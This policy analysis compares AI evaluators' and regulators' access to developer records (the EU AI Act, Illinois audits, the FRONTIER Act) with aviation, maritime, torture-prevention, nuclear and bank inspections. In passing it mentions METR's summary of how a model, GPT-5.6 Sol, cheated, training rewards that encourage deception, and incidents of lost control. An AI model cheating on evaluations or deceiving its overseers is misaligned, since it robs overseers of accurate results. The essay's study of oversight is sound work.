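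Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access without a government order. Independent experts drafted the code, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet its legal duties and show the AI Office how it does so.

Signing the code is therefore voluntary, but a signatory's commitments aren't a purely private matter. The Commission can ask about external evaluations, as it did in August, and must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. This still doesn't give an evaluator a right to any particular record. If a developer offers METR a narrow selection of checkpoints, METR can complain to the AI Office, but only the Commission can compel the developer to provide more.

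### Who sees what the Commission finds

Everyone who applies the AI Act must respect confidential business information and trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Experts whom the Commission appoints have the same confidentiality duty as its officials and must maintain their own security protections. Margoni and King's *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026) describes a general design in which sensitive information goes to a narrow audience under confidentiality, while the public gets items such as the summary of training content.

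A developer can mark information as secret, but in formal proceedings the Commission can overrule that claim. Under the July rules, the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need to protect a real secret. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can still release the information, but it must give reasons and wait at least a week after notifying the company of its decision.

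In a formal European case, a public official who has seen the disputed material can decide whether to release it. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's voluntary agreements, under which METR and Apollo could do little about a redaction except tell readers about it.

But the Commission has no general duty under Article 92 or the July rules to publish the results of an evaluation. Mondaq expects the Office to publicise enforcement measures in some cases, but it's unclear whether the Office would publish anything if it tested a model and took no action. The Commission could see far more of a model than METR did in its voluntary evaluation in June and still publish far less than METR, which at least gave the public a summary of how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

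### What the Illinois audit will open

Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and limits its own officials' access to the evidence. The governor signed the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in early July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the first audits are due from 2028. The duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual and don't require an incident or suspicion.

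The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since accounting firms may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have little experience with formal audits. A small pool of auditors would reduce the developer's choice and make each client more valuable to an auditor that wants to be hired again next year.

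The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It can require the auditor to read documents on site, take no copies or notes, and keep the contents confidential. A ban on note-taking may protect a short trade secret, but it would make it much harder to compare thousands of test transcripts. The law doesn't require the developer to impose all these restrictions, so how useful the access is will depend partly on which ones it chooses.

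The audit examines whether the company complied and doesn't directly assess whether its models are safe. Law firms describe its scope slightly differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with the whole law, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to the section on safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. On either reading, much of the audit will check whether the company followed its own policy.

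The developer therefore has considerable influence over what the auditor can demand. If its framework commits it to review training environments for rewards that encourage deception, an auditor would need to see evidence of the reviews, but without that commitment the auditor would have much less reason to request rollouts and reward signals. The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the review of safeguards before release, but a developer can still reduce what an auditor may examine by making its commitments less specific.

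Illinois deals more directly than the EU with models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. The agency doesn't receive the underlying records, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a freedom of information request.

#### What the state and the public will see

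The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must explain the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and any significant failure to comply. This should let readers judge whether the auditor saw training records or relied mostly on policies and interviews.

In Illinois, the developer makes the redactions. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, but it does not have to say how much the missing passage mattered. METR, by contrast, states in its redaction statements whether missing material affected the conclusions.

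The Attorney General and the state agency receive the same redacted report. As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. This is a serious weakness, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant report but will have difficulty proving that a redaction was unjustified without seeing the redacted text.

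The legislators seem to have expected that the state would sometimes obtain more, since the law exempts any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers the state holds from freedom of information requests. One likely route is a lawsuit, because American courts can order the parties to hand over relevant evidence. But the Attorney General would first need enough reason to sue, and would obtain the records after any harm had occurred.

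Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit duty covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the largest developers, the fine would be trivial compared with the value of a training method they wanted to hide, and bad publicity may worry them more.

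The list of punishable violations includes failing to have the audit, but not withholding a record from the auditor. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the law requires. More simply, the auditor can note the refusal in the section of its report on what information it reviewed.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations. A developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, the state agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The outside auditor isn't on that list. An employee who wants to tell the auditor about a suppressed test result may have less protection than one who tells the state, even though the auditor would be better able to find the supporting records. Only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety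 incidents count as covered employees, so an engineer who merely notices something odd in a training run may not be protected.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the same group of large developers but don't require audits. Both require a developer to describe in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment, but neither gives those outsiders a right to see anything. Advocates had pushed for audits in both states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

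| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

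Incident reports give a state some information without an audit, but they can be very short. In Illinois, a developer has to supply the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a plain description, but doesn't have to attach transcripts or logs. From 2029, the state will publish anonymous, pooled information about incidents in an annual report, so the public may learn that several developers lost control of a model without learning which ones.

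The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would deal with the main weakness of the Illinois audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in Congress on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee independent verification organisations. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* explains that developers could keep sensitive material from the public but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies. The bill would exempt the assessment reports from freedom of information requests.

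This would let a federal official see what a developer had removed from its public report. Licensing could also let the government reject an assessor that was unqualified or too deferential to the developer, even if the developer still made the final choice. Much would depend on rules the Under Secretary would have to write after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to act on licensing and on the minimum contents of a safety framework.

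The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed no further action in early September. If Congress passes it, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law instead of its own law, provided the federal audit and incident rules were at least as strict. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work there.

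### Where governments still have to ask

American federal officials can examine advanced models before release if the developer cooperates. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. OpenAI's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are also voluntary, as is the White House Accord.

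Voluntary testing can still produce useful results. The American centre, for example, found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had an obvious interest in learning about. A developer has less reason to volunteer records that could embarrass it without helping it fix a product, such as a memo in which managers approved a release despite a poor result. An institute that works by agreement can ask for the memo but cannot penalise the company for refusing.

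A developer can also limit evaluators' time more easily when access depends on its consent. The UK AI Security Institute could ask for longer than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic could decline. Under the July rules, the Commission can set the deadline for access and specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer can't slow an evaluation with a poor connection.

A voluntary institute has one practical advantage over a regulator with fixed legal powers, which is that it can ask for any record, including an early checkpoint or a log from an unreleased model, without first proving that a particular article of a law covers it. The Commission's power to compel is strongest for a finished model's weights and source code, but asking may still get it more of the records that would show what training rewarded.

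## How do confidential inspections of states work, and what changed when they became mandatory?

Governments also submit to inspections, usually by an international body, and have argued for decades about who may read the results. Civil aviation is the clearest example of inspections going from voluntary to mandatory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, at first audited only states that asked for an audit, then began auditing all states about three years later.

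### Aviation audits by request

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state regulates the safety of its own airlines, pilots and aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the international standards, but for most of its history it did not check whether governments enforced them. In 1996 it started a Safety Oversight Programme to assess how well they did so. ICAO assessed only states that requested it, paid for most of the work with voluntary contributions, and kept the detailed reports confidential.

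ICAO's *32nd Session of the Assembly* (1998) reports that by 30 June 1998, 86 of 185 member states had asked for an assessment and ICAO had completed 62. Warwick, writing in Flight International that autumn, gives a slightly later count of 85 requests and 70 completed audits. On either count, more than half of the member states had not requested an assessment.

Assad Kotaite, the president of ICAO's Council, told Warwick that the voluntary programme had been very successful. He thought the audits had shown that governments fell short of the standards because they were badly informed or lacked money or the necessary laws, not because they were unwilling to follow them. That may have been true of the states that volunteered, but the audits could not show whether it was true of those that did not.

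In November 1997 delegates from 145 states met in Montreal and called for regular, mandatory audits of every ICAO member. The ICAO Assembly approved the audits by consensus on 2 October 1998.

### Why states accepted compulsion

Each state had an interest in seeing the others audited, because even a government that supervises its own airlines well can have badly maintained foreign aircraft flying over its territory. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) explains that a pilot licensed in one country may fly all over the world, and an aircraft maintained in one country flies through the airspace of many others. The first mandatory audits therefore covered pilot licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, which ICAO considered the most "exportable" parts of aviation.

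The US Federal Aviation Administration was also already sorting foreign regulators into categories, and the European Commission was running its own checks on foreign aircraft. Other countries resented this, according to FlightGlobal, and both authorities welcomed the prospect of ICAO taking over. "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role," one Commission regulator said. A state that opposed ICAO's audits would still have faced the American and European checks, over which it had no vote.

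The terms were also fairly mild. ICAO assured its members that audits would not infringe their sovereignty, because each state would correct its own deficiencies, with help if needed. In 1997, delegates refused to let ICAO keep a blacklist and left audits of airports and air traffic control voluntary. In 1998, the members agreed to use the results only for safety, which FlightGlobal describes as a way to prevent commercial exploitation. The first three years of audits would cost $5 million for all 185 states.

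ICAO did gain one threat, Learmount reported just before the vote. It could publish an audit's results after six months if safety problems remained unresolved, and Kotaite said the fear of publicity would make the audits effective. ICAO was reluctant to carry out the threat. In November 2004 its Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, rejected a proposal to publicly name 36 states that had made little progress on their deficiencies, according to *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007).

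### How an aviation audit runs

ICAO audits a government's supervision of aviation and leaves the inspection of individual airlines to that government. Since 2005 it has covered nearly all its safety standards in a single two-phase audit.

In the first phase, the state completes a questionnaire about its aviation industry and a checklist that compares its rules with each ICAO standard. ICAO reviews the answers together with the state's laws, manuals and procedures, and uses them to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. In the second phase, the auditors visit the country to check whether the answers are true and whether the aviation authority does what its documents describe.

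The state then receives a draft report and has 45 days to comment on the findings. It submits a corrective action plan, which ICAO assesses, and later sends evidence that it has carried the plan out. Rosenkrans found that even when ICAO had accepted a detailed plan, the finding typically stayed open until an ICAO mission confirmed that the problem had been fixed, and that an offer to study whether a fix was feasible was not enough to close it.

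ICAO planned in 2004 to visit every member at least once in six years. In 2013 it moved to continuous monitoring, in which states keep information up to date on a website and ICAO chooses which states to visit based partly on risk. Auditors mark a long list of questions satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and each state receives a percentage score for "effective implementation" based on the results.

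The audited state doesn't choose its auditors, but other states supply many of them. ICAO has never had the money to employ all the auditors it needs, so it borrows experts from national authorities for anything from a single mission to several years. These experts know the work well. They may also expect colleagues from elsewhere to audit their own country, which could make them either fair or lenient.

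### Participation and findings after 1999

Audits under the mandatory universal programme began in March 1999. ICAO (2004) reports that it had audited 181 of its 188 members by 31 July 2004. It had not audited the other seven, which included Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, mainly for security reasons. Coverage had risen from about a third of members under the voluntary programme to 96 percent, although the mandatory programme had also run for longer.

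The audits found serious gaps in much of the world:

| Area of government oversight | Share of audited states with problems |
|---|---|
| Aviation laws and regulations | 52% |
| The aviation authority and its technical staff | 51% |
| Licensing and training of personnel | 44% |
| Certification of airlines | 41% |
| Approval and surveillance of maintenance organisations | 24% |

All but eight of the audited states submitted a plan to correct their problems. ICAO attributes the eight failures mainly to a lack of money and expertise.

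ICAO then went back to 152 of the states and found that 36 of them, about 24 percent, had not made the expected progress. Thirty-four of the 36 had acute trouble recruiting qualified staff, often because airlines paid better, and ICAO thought very few lacked the political will to improve. In many of these states the auditors could not find essential documents, such as airlines' operations manuals, or the records of some inspections. When government inspectors did find serious faults at an airline, their findings seemed to have no effect on whether it kept its certificate. An audit on paper would probably have missed this problem, which appears only when someone compares the inspection file with the licensing decision.

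Kotaite's diagnosis therefore held up fairly well once ICAO had audited nearly every state. Making the audits mandatory gave auditors access, but it provided no money for airworthiness inspectors.

Repeat audits also showed that supervision had deteriorated in some states. In audits between 2022 and 2024, scores rose by an average of about 11 points in 25 states and fell by an average of about 17 points in 17 states, according to ICAO (2025). A government whose authority is losing staff has little reason to invite an audit, so a voluntary programme might have missed some of these declines.

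By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 members, and 133 of them scored at least 60 percent. The number of fatal accidents has fallen since 1999 even though traffic has grown. ICAO compares the number of accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999, and credits its audits along with other safety efforts. The comparison is weak evidence about the audits because it can't separate their effect from that of better aircraft, training and navigation.

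### Who may read the audit

Mandatory audits brought little disclosure at first. ICAO gave the full report to the audited state and a summary to every other government. Access then widened, first among governments and later to the public.

| Date | What other governments could read | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| From 1999 | A summary of each audit, sent by letter | Whatever the audited state chose to release |
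| By early 2007 | The full report, on a secure website | Excerpts about states that had agreed |
| From 23 March 2008 | The full report, on a secure website | At least a one-page chart of results, or a long report if the state preferred |

FlightGlobal reports that Kotaite announced the wider circulation among governments after a run of airline crashes. In March 2006, the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to release audit results to the public, although many had worried that readers would misinterpret them. By the end of that year, 87 of ICAO's 189 members had volunteered to let it post excerpts. Public release became mandatory in March 2008.

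The 2006 agreement was a compromise that let each state decide how much to release. The minimum was a chart that rates the state from 1 to 10 on each of eight elements of safety oversight, next to the world average. The chart can show that a country scores poorly on surveillance of its airlines, but not whether it has too few inspectors or inspectors who never leave the office. The longer reports, which averaged 152 pages, show what the auditors found and which findings the state disputed, but they are still abridged versions of the confidential report.

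AeroSafety World (2008) reported that by July 2008 all members had agreed to some public release. Of the 76 whose choices were known, 61 had chosen the chart alone and 15 the long report. In the previous round, when states could choose to publish nothing, 162 had agreed to release something, and 75 of those had released a full summary report.

Australia had published its entire confidential 1999 report on a government website. In the new round it agreed to only a chart on ICAO's site. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had all released full summary reports before, did the same. The two rounds are not strictly comparable, because the new long reports were probably more revealing than the old summaries, and a state could still publish more on its own website. But judging by the figures, a mandatory minimum can become the normal level of disclosure for states that used to exceed it.

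The rule may have helped persuade some states that had published nothing to release their results. Indonesia, Jordan, Sudan, and Trinidad and Tobago had released no results from the first round, but all four posted long reports in the second. Indonesia's 272-page report showed that the country fell short on about 45 percent of what ICAO checked, compared with a world average of about 40 percent.

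Of the five permissions involved in an audit, states had given up the right to refuse but kept much of the control over publication. ICAO makes one important exception. When it finds what it calls a significant safety concern, such as an airline flying with a certificate it should not have, it can tell the public without waiting for the state to choose a format. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns remained unresolved, and ICAO publicly named the six states involved, including Russia and Ecuador.

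ICAO is more secretive about its separate audits of aviation security, which check defences against hijacking and bombs. At the end of 2024 it had 24 unresolved security concerns in 11 states, which it posted on a secure portal. Public warnings about unsafe airlines can help passengers, but a public warning about an airport's weak screening could also help an attacker.

### What happens when a state puts off its audit

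A mandatory audit still needs the host's cooperation, since ICAO can't send a team into a country that won't issue visas. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) contains a draft resolution with much weaker language than the word "mandatory" suggests. The resolution "urges" members to accept audits "as much as practicable", a phrase also used in a 2004 draft.

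Few states refuse outright, but some ask for a delay. Between 2022 and 2024 ICAO postponed ten safety activities at states' request and carried out 97. Delays were much more common in the security programme, where states asked to postpone about 30 percent of audits. Many requests came too late for ICAO to prepare an audit of another country instead, so it did fewer audits.

A state that wants to postpone an audit must now ask at least 120 days before the visit, and ICAO can invite it to pay any costs that ICAO can't recover. ICAO also tells other governments about the postponement and the reason for it. If the state keeps delaying, ICAO can formally demand information and may eventually declare a significant safety concern, which could become public. ICAO can therefore treat a prolonged refusal as a possible sign of danger without having to prove what the state is hiding.

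Other governments can also impose consequences, such as restricting flights by the country's airlines. This gives ICAO's audits more force, although ICAO cannot fine anyone.

### Shipping made the same change through its treaties

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping, followed a similar path about a decade later. Its audits examine how well a state carries out its treaty duties towards ships under its flag, ships that visit its ports, and its own coast. States could volunteer for an audit from 2006. The audits became mandatory on 1 January 2016, and the IMO planned to audit each member about every seven years.

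The IMO's audit scheme was voluntary, but European Union members had a legal duty to take part. A 2009 EU directive required them to ask for an audit at least once every seven years and to publish the outcome, subject to their own confidentiality laws.

The IMO gave its mandatory audits a firmer legal basis than ICAO did. ICAO relied on a resolution of its Assembly, while the IMO's members amended several shipping treaties, including the main convention on safety at sea. Such amendments to that convention take effect unless enough governments object by a deadline, so a state that said nothing became bound to accept audits. This is a weak form of standing consent, because the government agreed long ago to a procedure for changing the treaty and may never have actively approved the audits.

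Full audit reports remained restricted after the audits became mandatory. Only the audited state and the IMO receive the final report, unless the state allows others to read it. Other member governments receive an executive summary. The IMO also combines findings from many audits into a consolidated report that does not identify the states. Officials can learn from it which duties governments most often neglect, but a shipowner can't use it to decide where to register a ship. METR similarly pooled its findings in its 2026 report on four AI companies.

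ICAO members had been reading one another's full audit reports for years by the time the IMO made its audits mandatory. IMO members could have adopted the same practice, but they chose more limited sharing.

### Inspecting prisons and police stations

Since 1989, the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture has had the right to ask prisoners how the police treated them, under a convention that European governments adopted in 1987. An interior ministry might fear such questions more than a transport ministry has reason to fear an aviation audit. The committee belongs to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union.

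A government that joins the convention gives standing consent to visits to any place where a public authority holds people against their will, including prisons, police stations, immigration centres and psychiatric hospitals. The committee tells the government that it intends to visit, but can arrive at a particular police station without warning. Its members can move around inside without restriction and speak to detainees in private.

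A government can object to a visit at a particular time or place only in exceptional circumstances and on grounds listed in the convention, such as national defence, serious disorder or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. The government and the committee must then immediately discuss how the committee can do its work. An objection may therefore delay or change a visit, but the government must still allow it.

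Unannounced visits can produce evidence that a government would be unlikely to supply and that a request for documents would not reveal. In the early 1990s, a delegation found a low bed fitted with eight straps at a police headquarters in Ankara. The bed matched detainees' descriptions of the furniture to which the police had tied them for electric shocks.

#### Publication by consent

After a visit, the committee sends the government a report with recommendations. The report stays confidential unless the government asks for it to be published, in which case the committee must publish it with the government's comments. The convention's negotiators accepted this confidentiality because it made governments more willing to allow deep access.

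Governments have nevertheless agreed to publish roughly nine in ten of the committee's reports. Publication became expected, and a state that withholds a report invites suspicion. Some governments, including those of Finland, Sweden and Ukraine, have agreed in advance to automatic publication. They no longer decide on each report separately, which removes the temptation to withhold an embarrassing one.

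The average doesn't show the cases that matter most. Russia, for example, released only a few of the reports on its prisons and police. Governments also control when reports are published, and a report that appears years after a visit is of little use to the people the committee met there. The published reports alone give a somewhat flattering picture of detention in Europe, because the worst findings may be in the unpublished ones.

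The committee's only sanction is a public statement, which it can issue if a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions in line with the recommendations. Two-thirds of the committee's members must agree, and the government must first have a chance to respond. The statement can reveal findings that would otherwise have stayed secret. The public learned about the bed in Ankara from the committee's first such statement, in December 1992.

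The committee has issued only about a dozen statements since. Four concerned Russia, but it has also used the power against democracies. In 2017 it criticised Belgium for failing over many years to guarantee basic services to prisoners when guards went on strike. Turkey received a second statement in 1996 and began to allow publication of the committee's reports a few years later. The statements may have been only part of the reason, because Turkey was also under other pressures, including its hope of joining the European Union.

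This arrangement favours the public more than OpenAI's control over redactions does. A government can keep an ordinary report secret, but it can't hide a refusal to act indefinitely, because the committee can decide on its own to speak publicly.

### Nuclear inspectors and the sites nobody declared

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. They compare the state's accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. Inspectors must protect any commercial secrets they learn, and the state can object to individual inspectors.

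This system worked badly in Iraq. Inspectors regularly accounted for the country's declared nuclear material on visits to Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors had been visiting.

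The earlier inspectors had established whether the declared material was still there, as they were asked to, but they had no routine way to find out whether the declaration was complete. An auditor who checks every file in a folder supplied by an AI developer has the same difficulty.

The IAEA could request a special inspection at an undeclared place, but it had not used this power to look for hidden sites. Its governing board reaffirmed the power in February 1992, and North Korea soon tested it.

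North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and chemical traces suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over a longer period. The United States also supplied satellite photographs of two places that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. Analyzing that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made.

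In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. On 12 March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

The inspectors never got into the two sites on the terms they had asked for, but they had still learned that North Korea's declaration was probably false, because they compared it with evidence that North Korea had not selected. METR's investigators tested OpenAI's transcripts in a similar way, but OpenAI had supplied both sets of data, so the check was much less independent than one using satellite photographs from another government.

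#### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with what inspectors had missed in Iraq. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make parts for enrichment equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places to check that the declaration is complete. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but may give two hours or less for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

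The protocol also lets inspectors wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material in places they don't routinely inspect. A state can clear equipment out of a room in a day, but removing every particle is much harder.

In exchange, the state can insist on managed access, under which it may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets or sensitive information. It can't use these limits to stop the inspectors from answering their question, and if the limits would prevent an answer, it must offer another way to get one. Chemical-weapons inspections of private plants use a similar arrangement.

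The IAEA's conclusion about a state depends on how much access it has. If the state has only the basic agreement, the agency can conclude that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and the agency has completed its assessment without finding signs of anything hidden, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency publishes these conclusions in an annual statement and gives governments a more detailed report with restricted circulation.

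More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but each had to agree to it separately. Iran signed it in 2003 without ratifying it, and applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Iran remained legally bound by its basic safeguards agreement throughout. A state under mandatory inspection can therefore still choose whether to accept the kind of inspection most likely to find a hidden programme.

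### What "mandatory" means if a state can leave

An inspection treaty binds a state only while the state belongs to it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Other governments disputed whether this was legal, but inspectors could not enforce their view, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

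The torture-prevention convention has a longer notice period of twelve months. Russia remained a party after the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022, but in September 2025 its president signed a law to denounce the convention. Russia had withheld most of its reports for decades and had received more public statements than any other country. Having already expelled Russia, the Council of Europe had little left to threaten it with.

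A government can leave the Chicago Convention too, on a year's notice, but it has a very strong reason not to, because other countries rely on the convention when they accept foreign pilots' licences and aircraft certificates. A state that left to avoid an embarrassing audit could put its airlines' international business at risk. This helps explain why ICAO has been able to audit nearly every member with little formal power, while the IAEA lost access to North Korea despite a binding treaty and the Security Council's involvement.

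What a state would lose by leaving therefore matters more than whether inspections are called mandatory. The states that inspectors most want to see tend to have the least to lose, since a government that values a secret weapons programme above its trade and reputation has already decided to accept most of those losses. Easy exit also affects inspections of the states that stay, because an inspector who knows that a harsh demand could drive a government out has some reason to soften it. METR felt a similar pressure in its August inquiry at OpenAI.

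Even so, a state can't leave one of these treaties secretly. To withdraw from the non-proliferation treaty, North Korea had to notify the other parties and the Security Council and give its reasons. That notice gave other governments a warning months before they could have confirmed what was at the two sites. The companies in METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, could at first withdraw in secret. A developer could close that gap without a law by agreeing in its contract, before the auditor sees anything, that the auditor may announce a withdrawal and its date.

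## How do mandatory confidential inspections of firms work?

American banks and the firms that audit public companies both face mandatory inspections, and the inspectors keep some findings secret. The two regimes differ mainly in how long the secrecy lasts. A bank's ratings normally stay confidential indefinitely, while criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls become public unless the firm addresses them within a year.

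### What bank examiners can see

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) share the job of examining American banks. Examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They don't need to suspect wrongdoing first, and they normally examine each bank on site every 12 or 18 months.

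A dedicated Federal Reserve team also monitors each bank with more than $100 billion in assets throughout the year. The team meets managers regularly and reads the bank's internal risk reports. The Federal Reserve runs the same examination at several large banks, which lets it compare them. Examiners have long worked full time inside some of the biggest banks, much as METR's team now does at Anthropic, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

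Examiners grade a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and exposure to market risk. When examiners discover a weakness, they issue a formal finding telling the bank to fix it, immediately if the weakness is serious. If the bank's condition is bad enough, they can take enforcement action.

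The public sees very little of this. According to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, the confidential material includes examination reports, ratings, non-public enforcement actions, and a bank's own documents if they discuss supervisory matters. A bank generally needs the FDIC's approval to share this information with outsiders, so banks generally can't publicize their ratings, and journalists can't look them up. The agencies do publish formal enforcement orders.

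Supporters of this secrecy worry about bank runs. A bank invests or lends most of the money that customers deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If examiners published a poor rating, frightened customers could withdraw their money and cause a bank to fail that would otherwise have had time to recover.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank, written by staff who had not directly supervised it. The Federal Reserve also released 25 documents, most of which would normally have stayed confidential, because it considered the failure exceptional. Outsiders can therefore compare what examiners found with what they did about it, which is rarely possible for a bank.

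The bank had grown very quickly while interest rates were low, and had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw money. Supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses:

| Date | What supervisors found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **2020 to 2022** | Weak management of interest rate risk, in three successive examinations | Gave written or spoken advice, but issued no formal finding until November 2022 |
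| **November 2021** | Basic flaws in how the bank managed its liquidity | Issued six findings and left the rating unchanged |
| **May 2022** | An ineffective board, risk programme and internal audit | Issued three findings that required immediate action, then downgraded the bank in August |
| **From July 2022** | Repeated failures of the bank's own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter and still rated liquidity satisfactory |
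| **December 2022** | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Sent a memo to senior officials |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and 12 of them required immediate action. Yet the August 2022 downgrade was its first since at least 2017. The Federal Reserve found that the team had considered rating the bank's governance deficient in late 2021. Officials decided they didn't have enough support for that rating, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier.

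After the August downgrade, supervisors planned an agreement that would have committed the bank's directors and managers to fixing the problems. They spent more than seven months drafting it, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Customers would not have been warned even if supervisors had acted promptly because, as JD Supra points out, the agreement was an informal type of enforcement action that stays private.

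Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervision was also understaffed, and between 2017 and 2019 supervisors spent fewer and fewer hours on the bank even as it grew. The examiners already had access to the relevant records, so a stronger right to see documents would probably have made little difference.

The Federal Reserve's check on its own examiners also worked badly. Staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022 and praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. The Washington staff also helped supervise these banks, which the review acknowledges as a potential conflict of interest.

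#### What secrecy concealed

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take out another $100 billion the day after.

Outsiders could already see from the bank's accounts that it held a large number of bonds. They could not know that supervisors considered its board ineffective, or that liquidity had been the main concern in a confidential memo three months earlier. The bank's customers had a strong reason to want this information, because about 94 percent of its deposits exceeded federal insurance limits.

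The speed of the run supports the case for secrecy, since one alarming announcement was enough to start it. Publishing the memo in December 2022 might only have brought the collapse forward. Publishing the liquidity findings in November 2021, while deposits were still growing, would have carried less risk and might have pushed the directors to act. According to the Federal Reserve, the directors often treated supervisors' concerns as a compliance exercise. Nobody can test whether publicity would have changed this, but the timing of disclosure probably matters as much as whether it happens.

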